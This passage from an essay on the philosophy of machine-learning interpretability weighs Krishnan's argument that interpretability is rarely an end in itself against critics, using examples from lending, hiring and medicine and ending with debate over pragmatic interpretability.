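*Disciplining Deliberation* also observes that people don't usually want interpretability as an end in itself. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical definition captures it. She says people usually have another goal, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. There may be ways to achieve these goals that don't involve interpreting a model, and researchers who treat interpretability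 as the problem to solve will miss them.

A bank that worries about discrimination by district can compare approval rates between districts, or resubmit its past applications with the district changed. Neither test requires anyone to understand the model. Bassan and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently check whether a decision tree ever uses a given input. For perceptrons and multilayer networks, the same question is coNP-complete, so the bank may have to settle for testing a sample of applications.

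Justifying a network's output differs from describing what happens inside the network. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. A doctor who wants to justify relying on a diagnostic model might do better with a trial that compares its diagnoses with those of specialists.

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, similarly complained that researchers were proposing solutions before asking doctors or borrowers what they wanted. Some demands may be impossible to meet. If borrowers insist that whoever decides on a loan should know what a loan is, no explanation of a standard model will satisfy them. Lipton wanted researchers to choose between definitions of interpretability, whereas Krishnan wants them to talk about the goals where they can. She doesn't tell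 them to abandon the concept, and says she hasn't made "a decisive case" for doing so.

### Problems that nobody thought to test for

Krishnan's advice works well when people know what could go wrong. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* argues that they often don't, and Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly traced the need for explanations to goals that nobody can state completely. A bias test measures only the attributes someone chose to test, and the law often restricts collecting data on attributes such as race or disability.

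The paper gives two examples from automated hiring. A hospital that needed people to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with programming experience. Applicants for a clerk's job were rejected unless they mentioned floor-buffing. Nobody would have put floor-buffing on a list of biases to check. Once someone notices such a problem, a test can measure how much harm it does.

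Nobody listed these problems in advance, but they don't show that anyone had to understand the software to find them. A manager who read a few hundred rejected applications might have noticed the same patterns, and Krishnan could count that as a direct method. The pneumonia model that Lipton described is a better case for interpretability. Its predictions for patients with asthma agreed with the data, so testing its accuracy on similar data wouldn't have exposed the problem. A doctor who could read the model would notice that it treated asthma as a good sign. The case for interpretability is even stronger for the failures ARC worries about, which are too rare to appear in any test.

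Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" for two other reasons. Interpretability might be valuable in itself, and it might, like money, be useful for so many purposes that it is worth pursuing in general. We can explain why we want food or a train ticket without mentioning money, but it doesn't follow that we should stop earning money.

The comparison with money is the more promising of the two, but it assumes that one kind of understanding serves many purposes. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, seeing a simple formula helped people predict the model's output but not estimate apartment prices, so this kind of understanding was less widely useful than money. As for value in itself, Beisbart and Räz admit that science aims to understand things worth studying, and a bank's loan formula is less clearly worth studying than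 a tumour.

They also discuss people who have a right to an explanation of a decision. These people mostly want the reasons that justify it, as Krishnan would expect. But the bank can't honestly give its reasons for rejecting someone without knowing something about how its model reached the decision. A trial can show that the model is usually right, but not whether an applicant's debts counted against her. So some interpretability seems to be part of the solution for this goal, though far less than a full account of the model.

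### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

A compromise is to keep studying models but judge the results by what people can do with them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote does this for medicine, arguing that opacity is a problem if it gets in the way of making sure that a model works beyond the patients it learned from or helping doctors make good decisions with it. A hospital can test both without deciding whether its model is interpretable.

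*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a blog post from Stanford, says that the best interpretability techniques for language models tend to be those that people can use directly to improve a model. The essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers to stop aiming to fully reverse-engineer networks and to measure progress by results on tasks that matter for safety.

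*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, objects that judging interpretability methods by their practical results will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a network take extra work, and they have to compete with methods that use only its inputs and outputs. The methods that perform best will survive, whether or not they helped anyone understand the network. The post's example is a tool that describes a network's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activity led to the description, and the tool may invent thoughts that the network never had. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the network or to improving the results.

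If all we want is to catch a known kind of failure, this objection has little force. When testing a chatbot's answers catches as many dangerous ones as a more expensive study of its neurons, a company should use the cheaper test. ARC holds its own methods to a similar standard when it compares them with sampling. But a contest over known failures favours methods that are good at finding what somebody has already described, so it undervalues understanding where direct tests are weakest. In a fairer contest, one team would hide a flaw in a model, and two other teams would look for it without being told what kind of flaw it was, with only one of them allowed to look inside the model.
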